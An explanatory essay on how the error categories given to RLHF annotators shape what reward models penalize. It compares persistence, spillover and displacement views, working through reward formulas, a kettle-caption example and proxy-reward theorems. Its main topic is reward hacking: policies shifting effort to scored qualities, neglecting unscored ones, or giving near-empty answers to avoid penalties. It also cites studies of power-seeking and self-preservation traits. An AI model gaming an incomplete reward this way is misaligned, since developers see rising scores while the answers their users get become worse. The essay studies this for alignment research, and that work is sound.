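# Whether the error categories given to annotators shape what reward models learn to penalize

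## How marked errors become penalties in training

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This makes it fluent, but does not make its answers accurate or useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect judgments of the model's answers and use them to train it further, so that the kinds of answers that were approved become more likely. Those who give the judgments are called annotators, and they can be people or other AI models.

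Some annotators only pick the better of two answers, while others mark individual errors using an error taxonomy, which is a list of defined error types. For a model that describes images, the list might contain false objects, wrong attributes (a red kettle described as blue) and wrong relations (a kettle on the wrong side of the stove). Someone has to write the list before the marking starts, and no list covers every error. To learn whether the list determines which errors training removes, and what happens to the errors it leaves out, one has to follow a mark from the annotator's screen to the changed model.

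### From a preference to a score

The simplest feedback is an overall preference, a judgment that one output is better than another, without naming any kinds of error. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used such judgments to build OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Their contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer. The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the reward. They then trained the original model, called the policy at this stage, to produce answers with a high reward. People judge only a sample of the outputs, and the reward model scores the rest.

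The method is still widely used. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, calls it the standard paradigm for aligning language models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data from reinforcement learning among both its text and image data.

Turning "this one is better" into a number takes a statistical assumption. Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which the probability that an annotator prefers one answer depends on the gap between the two rewards:

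$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$. If two answers have equal rewards, the probability is 50%. A gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the pairwise loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{chosen answer beats rejected answer})$$

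Suppose the reward model scores one answer two points higher than another. If the annotator chose the higher-scoring answer, the loss is about 0.13. If the annotator chose the lower-scoring one, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the two scores toward the opposite order. Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF that the loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it.

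The loss doesn't include the annotator's reason for preferring one answer to another. An annotator may have rejected an answer for a false date, a rude tone or excessive length, and the reward model receives the same signal in each case. It has to learn from many pairs what the rejected answers have in common. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste among the things a reward model compresses into a single score, along with the effects of the annotator's culture and of the interface.

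Besides ranking outputs, InstructGPT's labelers answered yes-or-no questions about them, including whether an output contained a hallucination. These answers were kept as metadata, and the loss had no term for them. Even so, on tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model they were trained from. So a type of error can become rarer without having its own category in the reward. The drop cannot be credited to the preference loss alone, however, because the models also trained on human-written answers, and the labelers had instructions to weigh truthfulness when ranking.

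### From an error mark to a score

With typed feedback, annotators mark the kind of error and often the words that contain it, giving the reason that an overall preference leaves out. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes the general scheme, in which each category has its own reward model.

For most categories, the reward model is a classifier. Developers cut each output into segments, such as sentences or clauses. For the category "wrong attribute", they label a segment "has error" if it overlaps a mark of that category and "no error" otherwise. The classifier learns to predict the label from the segment and its context. If $p$ is the probability it assigns to "has error", its loss is $-\log p$ on a segment labeled "has error" and $-\log(1-p)$ on one labeled "no error". After training, it can score outputs that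 no annotator has seen.

*FGAIF* (Jing and Du, 2024) applied the scheme to image descriptions and used AI models as annotators. ChatGPT broke each segment into small factual claims about objects, attributes and relations. LLaVA 1.5, a model that accepts both images and text, then checked each claim against the image. If any claim failed, the whole segment was labeled as erroneous in that claim's category. Three classifiers, one per category, learned from these labels.

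When a reward model is trained on marked errors, unmarked segments stay in the training data as examples of acceptable text. Under the scoring rule of Wu and colleagues, each classifier gives a segment +1 if it predicts no error and -1 if it predicts an error. A sentence with a fault that no category covers can therefore get +1 from every classifier.

### From a score to a changed model

With several classifiers in place, the developers need one number per output again. The combined reward is a weighted sum of the category scores minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Written for a whole output $y$, it is

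$$R(y) = \sum_k w_k\, s_k(y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

In the first term, $s_k(y)$ is the score from category $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight the developers give that category. In the second, $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the current policy assigns to the output, $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In practice, Wu and colleagues compute the reward for each word piece and add each category score at the end of the segment it concerns, so the training algorithm can use the score's position to locate the problem in the output.

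Training then runs in a loop. The policy generates outputs, the classifiers score them, and an algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters to make outputs with a high combined reward more probable. Annotators take no part in this loop, so their marks affect the policy only through the classifiers' predictions.

The drift penalty exists because a reward model is reliable only on outputs similar to those it learned from. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty preserves variety and keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The penalty also affects errors outside the taxonomy. If the starting model often gets colors wrong and no category scores colors, the reward term doesn't reward getting them right, while the drift penalty penalizes departures from the old habits.

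Rafailov and colleagues also give the exact solution to this optimization problem. If training could reach the best possible policy $\pi^*$, its probabilities would be

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\, e^{S(y)/\beta}$$

where $S(y)$ is the weighted sum of category scores and $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The new policy is the old one, reweighted. With $\beta = 1$, each point of penalty divides an output's probability by about 2.7 relative to an output without the penalty.

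Two variants change how judgments are used to train the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. Rubric rewards, surveyed in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), come from a weighted checklist of criteria, often written for a single prompt. A model called the verifier decides which criteria each output meets.

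### Where the taxonomy enters

The error categories given to annotators can affect what annotators notice, what the reward model learns to score, and the size of the penalty for each kind of error.

A list of error categories directs annotators' attention, and the format of the task limits what they can record even when they notice something else. A current example is the prompt in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), which describes a system for finding false statements in AI-written text about images. The annotator, itself a model, must mark the smallest stretch of text that contains an error. The labels include misread text and wrong counts, and an "other" label extends the list to false statements that fit nowhere else. But the annotator must also return the text exactly as given, without adding a word, so it can't mark an omission, meaning something true that the output should have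 contained. For example, if the description never mentions a cat that is in the image, there is no text to mark.

Errors that annotators mark may never reach the reward model, as happened with InstructGPT's hallucination flags. Error categories can also be merged before training. For *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023) had people label segments of 16,000 image descriptions as accurate, inaccurate or "analysis", meaning subjective comment with no visual basis, such as a remark on the vibrancy of urban life. They trained one reward model on all three classes and another on two, with analysis counted as accurate. The two-class model gave low scores to false statements but tended to give very high scores to analysis, which favored descriptions full of commentary over descriptions full of facts. The problem was smaller with three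 classes. The paper reports this from initial experiments and does not quantify the difference, but the annotators' labels were the same in both cases, so merging the two classes is the likely cause.

An error category with a small weight in the reward may hardly influence the policy, even if it is on the annotators' list and has a working classifier. When Wu and colleagues cut the weight on irrelevant text from 0.4 to 0.2 and left the other weights unchanged, the policy's answers grew longer by almost half.

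### Three captions for one picture

A small example puts the pieces together. An image shows a stove, a red kettle to its left and a cat on the floor. The policy can produce three captions:

- Caption A is "A stove."
- Caption B describes everything correctly but adds a toaster that is not there.
- Caption C mentions the stove, the kettle and the cat but calls the kettle blue and puts it on the right.

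This example assumes that each marked error lowers a caption's score by one point, all categories have equal weight, and the classifiers make no mistakes. It also assumes that the starting model produces each caption a third of the time and that $\beta = 1$. The table gives the score of each caption under three taxonomies and, in brackets, how often the best possible policy would produce that caption after training.

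| Error taxonomy | Caption A | Caption B | Caption C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only | 0 (42%) | -1 (16%) | 0 (42%) | A and C |
| Objects, attributes, relations | 0 (67%) | -1 (24%) | -2 (9%) | A |
| Objects, attributes, relations, omissions | -2 (21%) | -1 (58%) | -2 (21%) | B |

The image and the captions are the same in every row. When the list includes only objects, the toaster is the only error that counts, so Caption C, which makes two false statements about the kettle, ties with Caption A, which makes none. Adding attributes and relations lowers Caption C to -2. Caption A then has the highest score because it says almost nothing that could be false. Once omissions count, Caption A loses two points for leaving out the kettle and the cat, and Caption B scores highest.

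The weights assigned to each error type can cancel the effect of adding omissions to the taxonomy. Caption A has two omissions and Caption B has one false object, so B scores higher only if the penalty for an omission is more than half the penalty for a false object. If a false object subtracts 1 point and an omission subtracts 0.25, A scores -0.5 and B scores -1, so A ranks first again.

The problem remains even if the policy can also produce a fourth caption that is complete and correct. That caption scores 0 under every list, but "A stove." also scores 0 under the first two, and only the list with omissions penalizes it. A taxonomy that covers only false statements penalizes a nearly empty description no more than a full and accurate one, so which of them the policy produces depends on what it tended to produce before training.

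An unlabeled error is a real fault that no category covers. Under the objects-only list, the blue kettle and the missing cat are both unlabeled errors. Training can affect such errors in three ways.

Persistence means that unlabeled errors stay about as frequent after training as before. For example, the policy might shift from Caption B to the complete and correct caption, and so stop describing toasters that aren't in the image, but still call red kettles blue just as often.

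Displacement means that unlabeled errors become more frequent because training penalizes the labeled ones. In the second row of the table, caption A, which has two omissions, rises from a third of outputs to two thirds, since saying little is the easiest way to avoid saying something false. The shift is this large in large part because the setup has only three captions, so probability taken from one can only shift to the other two, while a real policy has countless alternatives, many of them better than "A stove."

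Spillover means that unlabeled errors become rarer even though they aren't penalized directly. A policy penalized only for describing objects that aren't in the image might learn to rely more on the image in general, and so also get the kettle's color right.

The formula for the best possible policy cannot produce that last kind of spillover. Two captions with equal scores keep the probability ratio they had in the starting model, so under the objects-only list Caption C never becomes less likely relative to Caption A. If real training makes unlabeled errors rarer relative to equally scored alternatives, the cause must be something the example assumes does not happen. Annotators may mark errors that are not on the list. A classifier that learned from false objects may also give low scores to false colors. Or the policy may be unable to change how it names objects without also changing how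 it describes them, because the same parameters affect both.

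## Three views of how much the categories matter

Persistence, spillover and displacement each imply a different view of how much the categories matter. On the persistence view, training removes only the listed errors and leaves the others unchanged. On the spillover view, the categories are secondary, because a capable model learns a general notion of a bad answer from almost any sensible feedback. On the displacement view, every finite list makes some unlisted errors worse, because training moves effort toward whatever earns reward. Few researchers defend any of these views in full. Most argue for a single step in the reasoning, and several papers contain evidence for more than one view.

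### Why the categories might decide

An annotator who gives an answer one overall score has to weigh its faults against each other, and the score doesn't show the weights. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) estimated them in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. One group of crowdworkers marked 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition, refusals of reasonable requests and misstatements of information in the request. A separate group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusals lowered it most, while factual mistakes and misstatements of the request lowered it much less. Four kinds had no measurable effect, but they were also the rarest. A reward model that learned from such ratings would penalize refusals far more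 than factual mistakes without anyone having chosen those priorities, a choice that a taxonomy requires someone to make.

Supporters of the persistence view also say that concrete definitions help annotators agree. The same study supports this only in part. Agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.64 for factual mistakes to 0.94 for refusals. All ten categories came with a short definition, so the difference probably comes from how easy each error is to spot. The study had no group that marked errors without definitions, so it couldn't measure how much the definitions improved agreement.

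Marking the words that contain an error also narrows the text the reward model has to account for from a whole answer to a single clause.

The weights in a rubric determine how much reward an answer loses for failing each criterion. Suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and a perfect answer earns a reward of 1. An answer that fails the second criterion loses 0.3, regardless of how it does on the other two. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) builds a training method on this property. An answer that meets one of the three criteria earns more than an answer that meets none, so the policy gets credit for partial progress. Random mistakes in judging the criteria also tend to cancel out when there are many criteria, provided the mistakes are independent.

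An overall verdict does not penalize a fault by a fixed amount, because the answer's other qualities also affect the verdict. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) analyzes this effect for a judge who compares two pieces of writing when the developers want to reward originality. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if one story is one point ahead on originality and the judge considers nothing else, it wins 73% of the time. If the judge considers everything, and the more original story is one point behind on coherence, the two gaps cancel and it wins 50% of the time. The comparison then carries no information about originality. If the more original story is two points behind on coherence, it loses 73% of the time, and the training data favor the less original story.

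It follows that a fault without a category goes unpenalized, and training does not push a policy to stop committing it. This assumes that reward models keep the categories separate. Otherwise, a model trained to penalize false dates might also penalize false names. *LexReward* (2026) offers weak evidence that they do keep them separate. It trained a separate legal reward model for each of three quality dimensions, all from the same starting model, and found that the resulting parameter changes had little in common. The evidence is weak because, in a model with very many parameters, two changes can point in almost perpendicular directions and still lower the score of the same bad answer.

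Annotators who have seen a list of attributes may follow it even when they are giving an overall preference. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators explained their choices in writing, and a language model sorted the explanations by the factors they mentioned. Factors close to the dataset's five attributes (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) accounted for 90.1%, compared with 5.9% for style and 1.4% for sycophantic factors, such as similarity to the prompt. The researchers attribute this to their guidance, which told annotators to focus on substance. But every annotator had that guidance, so there was no comparison group, and people can be influenced by style without mentioning it.

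Annotators' marks for a specific type of error can also reflect a bad general impression of the answer. Hosking and his coauthors showed some annotators an answer next to a question it didn't belong to. The mismatch makes the answer irrelevant but doesn't change whether its facts are true, and the instructions told annotators to judge facts in absolute terms. Annotators still marked more factual errors in it. If this happens often, a classifier for one kind of error partly learns what annotators dislike overall.

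### Why the categories might be secondary

Supporters of the spillover view see such leakage as close to the purpose of collecting human judgments. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, argues that people cannot write down what they want from a model as a precise function to optimize. They can, however, tell a good answer from a bad one, which is much easier than writing a good one. To write a list of errors, people must first try to specify what they want, which is harder than judging answers. Many projects deliberately avoid this. According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), those who collect preferences often leave the criteria open, especially when the annotators are experts, and rely on the reward model to learn them implicitly.

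*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in law. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote responses to 30 realistic legal tasks, with the prompt varied to produce three intended levels of quality for each task. Practicing lawyers scored some responses against detailed rubrics by legal experts, with points off for hallucinations and irrelevant material. In other cases they saw two responses and picked the better one. Their picks matched the intended quality order far better than their rubric scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 against 0.150, where 1 means a perfect match. Picking also took less than half the time.

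Those two numbers exaggerate the contrast, because with three responses per task, swapping two neighbors lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5. When the researchers scored individual judgments instead of whole rankings, the picks matched the intended order 66.9% of the time and the rubrics 54.2%. The intended order is also an assumption, since a prompt that asks for better work may change the look of a response as well as its substance, and both would affect a side-by-side comparison. Still, language models acting as judges showed the same pattern as the lawyers. Yang and colleagues suggest that experienced professionals recognize qualities, such as persuasiveness and strategic judgment, that rubric writers find hard to spell out.

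The second half of the argument is that a capable model generalizes. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) came close to testing this directly. In constitutional AI, a model compares pairs of answers according to a written principle, and a reward model learns from its choices. The researchers, at Anthropic, first wrote principles against five named traits: stated desires for power, for self-preservation and for self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on having an identity. They then wrote principles based only on which answer was better for humanity. In one comparison, they changed only the principles and kept the same questions and answer pairs.

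At the largest size, 175 billion parameters, the reward model with the general principles did nearly as well as the one with the named traits on several of nine test sets. The general-principles model was weak on insistence on identity, where it preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. The named-traits model also penalized unnamed traits, such as narcissism and Machiavellianism. Neither result held at every size. The general principles worked well only at 175 billion parameters, after performance jumped above 52 billion. Because models have become far more capable since 2023, this dependence on size favors the spillover view today.

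The experiment doesn't fully remove the list, though. A language model had generated its training questions from a few examples to test for the five traits, so the list still determined which behavior the reward model saw, even where it no longer determined the verdict. Kundu and colleagues also found that the reward model with five named traits was notably worse at judging general harmlessness than one trained on broad feedback about helpfulness and harm. They concluded that detailed principles still give finer control over specific harms.

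*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models, makes a similar tradeoff. It acknowledges that clear rules are predictable and make violations easier to identify, but it generally favors judgment because rules fail to anticipate every situation and because training on even narrow behavior often has broad effects on the model. In its example, a model trained to recommend professional help whenever an emotional topic comes up, even when this doesn't serve the user, might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping.

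That example shows a weak point in the spillover view, which is that feedback on one thing can change another for the worse. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured how often and how much this happens. They strengthened 24 traits, such as cooperation, spitefulness and power-seeking, one at a time in three models, using instructions, examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. Each time, they measured how the other traits changed. The average change in the other traits was typically about a quarter of the change in the target trait (a median ratio of 0.27).

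The quarter counts changes in both directions. When the researchers fine-tuned models to be more cooperative, the models also complied more with harmful requests, by 0.84 on the study's standardized scale. The side effects were hard to predict, and forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 had a rank correlation of only about 0.35 with the measured effects of fine-tuning. Some changes also appeared whichever trait the researchers targeted. So if unlisted errors fall after training on a list, the list may not be the cause, since training on anything might have lowered them. Character traits are also very different from errors about colors or dates, so the ratio of a quarter may not apply to an error taxonomy.

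### Why any finite list might displace errors

The displacement view comes from economics. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many employment contracts pay a fixed wage instead of rewarding measured results. One of their cases is a plan to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to teach what the tests measured. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece produce more goods of lower quality if quality is hard to measure.

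In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an agent (the teacher or worker) divides effort among several tasks, and effort is a burden to the agent. The principal (the employer) cares about all the tasks but pays for measured results. Paying for one task makes the agent work harder on it and draws attention away from the unpaid tasks. If an unmeasured task is essential, and the agent is willing to do some work for a flat wage, the best contract may contain no performance pay. This result holds even for an agent who doesn't mind risk.

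*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) extends the comparison to AI by treating a reward function as a contract that inevitably leaves things out. An error taxonomy fits this description well because it specifies only some of what the developers want, and the policy is the party that acts on it.

A numerical example shows the mechanism. Suppose a model has 100 units of effort to divide among four qualities of an answer: true facts, correct sources, clear wording and completeness. Each quality is worth the square root of the effort it gets, so the first few units on a quality help more than later ones. If $e_i$ is the effort on quality $i$, the true value of the answer is

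$$V = \sqrt{e_1} + \sqrt{e_2} + \sqrt{e_3} + \sqrt{e_4}, \qquad e_1 + e_2 + e_3 + e_4 = 100$$

An even split is best. Each quality gets 25 units and is worth 5, for a total of 20. If the taxonomy has no category for omissions, completeness earns no reward, and the policy earns the most reward by moving completeness's 25 units to the other three qualities.

| | Effort on each scored quality | Effort on completeness | Scored total | True total |
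|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 25 | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| Best split when completeness earns nothing | 33.3 | 0 | 17.3 | 17.3 |

The reward rises by 15% while the answer gets 13% worse. Developers who look only at the reward see progress.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved general results of this kind. In its model, a human cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and the human's utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute of the state $s$. Possible states must satisfy a constraint, $C(s) \le 0$, and $C$ also rises with every attribute. The human gives a robot a proxy reward function that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot increases the proxy reward for as long as it can.

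Their first theorem is that if the process settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, which would free some room under the constraint, and use that room to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would go up, so the process would not have settled. This is why effort on completeness falls to zero in the example above.

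The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. The main one is that, for every level of utility $u$, the set

$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

is compact. Roughly, this means that a sufficiently large change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than $u$. The condition holds when, for instance, each attribute matters less and less, relative to the room it takes up, as it grows, and the attributes contribute separately to both utility and the constraint (together with a technical requirement on how fast the constraint tightens). The other condition is that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. When both hold, optimizing any fixed proxy that leaves something out eventually pushes utility down to any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the human chose to include. The theorem also runs the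 other way: without compactness, some incomplete proxies escape this guarantee.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system that has values for four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of these values can add up to at most 100, so the arithmetic is the same as in the effort example, with each square in place of effort. When the proxy covers only revenue and engagement, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, so stopping early would have left the human better off.

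How far a real taxonomy can go wrong depends on the second condition. In the effort example, completeness can't fall below zero, and the true total can't fall below 17.3. Omissions in an image description are limited in a similar way, since a description can leave out at most everything in the image. False statements are limited only by the length of the output. A list without a category for fabrication can therefore lead to a larger loss than a list without one for omission, at least where outputs can be long.

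Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, restate the argument for current language models. They assume that quality has several dimensions, that evaluation covers only some of them, that training works and that the model's resources are finite. From these assumptions they prove that the model puts too little effort into the dimensions that evaluation misses. Unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, their formal model allows the policy to give some weight to unscored qualities. A parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 measures how much the reward, rather than the developers' real aims, drives behavior.

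In the effort example, setting $\lambda = 0.5$ gives completeness half the weight of the other qualities. Completeness then gets 7.7 units of effort instead of none, and the true total is 19.4 instead of 17.3. Most of the loss disappears even though the taxonomy is as incomplete as before. A pretrained model that already tends to give complete answers would have a similar effect, as would a drift penalty that keeps the model close to its pretrained behavior.

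Wang and Huang also address the hope that an overall judgment could cover every quality at once. They reply that a judge who returns one number gives the policy only one dimension of feedback, and so loses the most information. But in the effort example, a judge who reports the sum of all four qualities also returns one number, and the best way to raise it is the even split, worth 20. The outcome depends on which qualities move the score, and by how much. The risk with an overall judgment is that its weights are wrong, as they were when annotators cared more about refusals than about facts. In the example, a judge who gives completeness half its proper weight leads to the same 19.4.

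### Whether errors compete for the same resource

All three arguments for displacement assume that better performance on one quality means worse performance on another. Economists distinguish between substitutes and complements. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines two tasks as substitutes if effort on one raises the cost of additional effort on the other, and as complements if it lowers that cost.

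Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out what the difference means for pay. Take one task that the employer can measure perfectly and another that can't be measured at all. The best rate of pay for the measured task is

$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. $C_{12}$ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of a little more effort on the other, and $C_{22}$ is how quickly that cost rises with effort on the unmeasured task. Suppose $B_1$, $B_2$ and $C_{22}$ all equal 1. If the tasks don't interact, $C_{12}$ is 0 and the best rate is 1. If they are substitutes, the best rate drops to 0.5 when $C_{12} = 0.5$ and to zero when $C_{12} = 1$. If they are complements with $C_{12} = -0.5$, it rises to 1.5, because paying for the measured task also improves the unmeasured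 one.

The effort example changes in the same way. Suppose half of the effort on true facts also counts toward completeness, perhaps because checking facts turns up material that belongs in the answer. An even split of effort then gives a total of 21.1. When completeness earns no reward and the policy divides its effort among the other three qualities, the total is 21.4. Completeness still falls from 6.1 to 4.1, but the answer as a whole no longer gets worse. Wang and Huang concede that such links weaken their result, but maintain that some shortfall remains as long as an unscored quality doesn't depend entirely on scored ones.

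The shared resource is harder to identify in a language model. Wang and Huang point out that all computation is finite, but a limit forces trade-offs only when the model reaches it, and many corrections require nothing extra. Calling the kettle red takes as many words as calling it blue. Looking more closely at the image probably helps the model get the kettle's color and position right and tell whether there is a kettle at all, so those errors are complements. False statements and omissions are more likely to be substitutes, since a caption like "A stove." avoids false statements only by leaving things out. Length could also be a shared resource wherever developers limit or penalize it. On this reading, displacement and spillover can occur in the same training run, for different pairs of errors.

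Training on an incomplete list can improve answers overall even if it makes one kind of error worse, depending on where the policy starts. In the example, the policy split its effort perfectly before training, so such training could only do harm. If it had instead started with 85 units on true facts and 5 on each of the others, the true total would have been 15.9. Training without a category for completeness would have raised it to 17.3, although completeness would have fallen from 2.2 to zero.

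Wang and Huang's theorem has a related limit. It compares the trained policy with an ideal one, whereas displacement here means a change from the policy before training. Suppose completeness has half weight and gets 7.7% of all effort. If training also raised total effort to 325 units, completeness would be back at its old level of 25 units, though still below its ideal share. Unlisted errors can therefore become rarer than they were before training while the theorem remains true.

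Finally, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot maximizes its proxy. Training with a drift penalty stops well short of that, and developers can stop even earlier. In the paper's example, optimization is beneficial at first. The theorem describes where optimizing an incomplete reward eventually leads, but doesn't establish whether an ordinary training run gets that far.

### What each view predicts

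The views make different predictions at each stage of training.

| | Persistence view | Spillover view | Displacement view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Annotators mark an error far more often once it has a category | Annotators react to serious faults with or without a category | Attention to listed errors makes annotators miss more of the others |
| Reward model | An unlisted error barely changes the score | An unlisted error lowers the score | An output scores higher if it swaps a listed error for an unlisted one |
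| Trained model | Unlisted errors stay about as frequent | Unlisted errors become rarer | Unlisted errors become more frequent |
| Longer list | Each new category removes one more kind of error | New categories add little | Errors move to whatever the list still lacks |

The theory behind the displacement view concerns the trained model. The view's entry on labels extends that theory by treating the annotator's attention as another limited resource.

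Some results would fit more than one column. A reward model that ignores unlisted errors is consistent with both persistence and displacement, since those errors go unpenalized in either case. Only the behavior of the policy trained with that reward model can distinguish the two. The cleanest test removes one category and keeps everything else the same, as Wu and colleagues did for question answering. Comparing the policy before and after training is a weaker test, because Hunter and colleagues saw some changes regardless of what they trained for.

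Error counts can also mislead. If training halves the length of descriptions, the number of wrong colors may halve only because the descriptions mention half as many colors. This would look like spillover in a count of errors per description, persistence in a count of errors per color mentioned, and displacement toward omissions in a measure of coverage. A study has to report at least the last two measures before its results can favor one view.

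On the displacement view, each category added to the list still helps when neglected qualities can fall only so far, even though errors keep moving to the qualities that remain unlisted. In the effort example, rewarding one of the four qualities leads to a true total of 10, rewarding two gives 14.1, three gives 17.3 and all four gives 20. When neglected qualities can fall without limit, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem applies whether the list lacks one attribute or ten.

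For that case, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the list during training. At each stage, the human puts in the proxy the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, lets the robot improve them a little, and then chooses again. They prove that every sufficiently small step raises true utility, provided the robot lowers an unmentioned attribute only when doing so helps the proxy. They also propose holding all unmentioned attributes at their current levels, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. The drift penalty in RLHF is a crude version of this, since it discourages good and bad changes alike.

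## Whether the categories change what annotators mark

A list of error categories could first make a difference in what annotators mark. A clean test would change the instructions while keeping the annotators' knowledge and values the same. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) came close to this with a simple driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

The researchers first taught people how the game awards points. In the paper's example, each move loses a point, a coin earns one and reaching the goal earns 50. People then chose between pairs of short paths. They could sensibly choose by adding up the points earned along each path, or by judging how far its moves fell short of the best possible play, which researchers call regret. Suppose one path makes three moves away from the goal and picks up a coin, while the other makes three moves toward the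 goal without reaching it. The first path scores higher, with -2 points against -3, even though the second is better play.

The researchers tried to steer people toward judging paths by points or by regret. Showing people each path's points or regret worked for both criteria (about 40 people per group), although nobody told them to use the numbers. Training people to calculate the criterion also worked (ten per group). Rewording the question had a weaker effect (nine per group). Compared with asking "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices toward points, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no statistically significant effect.

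The researchers then learned a reward function from each group's choices and checked how often it led to near-optimal play. Displaying the numbers and rewording the question each improved the result for both criteria. Training people to judge by regret also helped, but training them to add up points made the learned reward worse, even though their choices followed that criterion more closely. Every group had learned the same point values, so the instructions changed how people applied those values, and this changed the learned reward. But a path in a game contains no errors to mark, so the experiment can't show what happens to an error that is missing from a list.

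### What can happen to an unlisted error

Suppose annotators check image descriptions using a list of error categories that has none for attributes such as color. If a description calls a red kettle blue, they may miss the error, assign it to another category such as "wrong object", or notice it but have nowhere to record it.

An error that annotators miss or can't record counts as acceptable text in training. If they assign it to another category, the reward model still learns to penalize it, but as the wrong type of error. Adding an "other" label helps only with errors that annotators notice.

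A study could measure all three effects by giving two groups of annotators different category lists and asking experts to mark the same descriptions. Suppose the experts find 100 wrong colors and the group whose list includes attributes marks 80 of them. The group without that category marks 15 as wrong objects and mentions 45 more when asked afterward whether anything else was wrong. The second group noticed 60 errors, so removing the category caused 20 additional misses, moved 15 errors to another category and left 45 with no place on the form. The closest studies each have only part of this design.

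### Errors that annotators miss

Annotators can miss an error even when they have a category for it, a definition and a box to tick. Hosking and colleagues found that overall ratings give little weight to factual accuracy. They also tested whether an answer's tone affects how many factual errors people mark. They instructed models to answer cautiously, assertively or in their usual way, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers who checked the answers. The researchers also checked a subset of 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. The table shows the share of answers marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

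| Tone | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Usual | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the assertive answers the most accurate, while the researchers found them the least accurate. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be false. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' marks could learn to favor an assertive tone, even though the category was meant for factual errors. The researchers' marks are an imperfect standard because they knew what they were testing, but the two groups' marks for assertive answers differ more than tenfold.

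People had little reason to check carefully. They were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned a fixed 60 pence per pair of answers, so searching took time without raising their pay. The experiment can show that people missed errors, but not how many more they would have missed without the category, because everyone who marked errors had the same list.

The layout of the categories can also change how often annotators apply them. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 people to one of five layouts, all with the same definitions, for labeling 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. When both categories appeared on one screen, people marked 51.6% of tweets as offensive and 26.8% as hate speech. When each category had its own screen, they marked 54.4% to 59.0% as offensive and 28.2% to 33.5% as hate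 speech, depending on the order.

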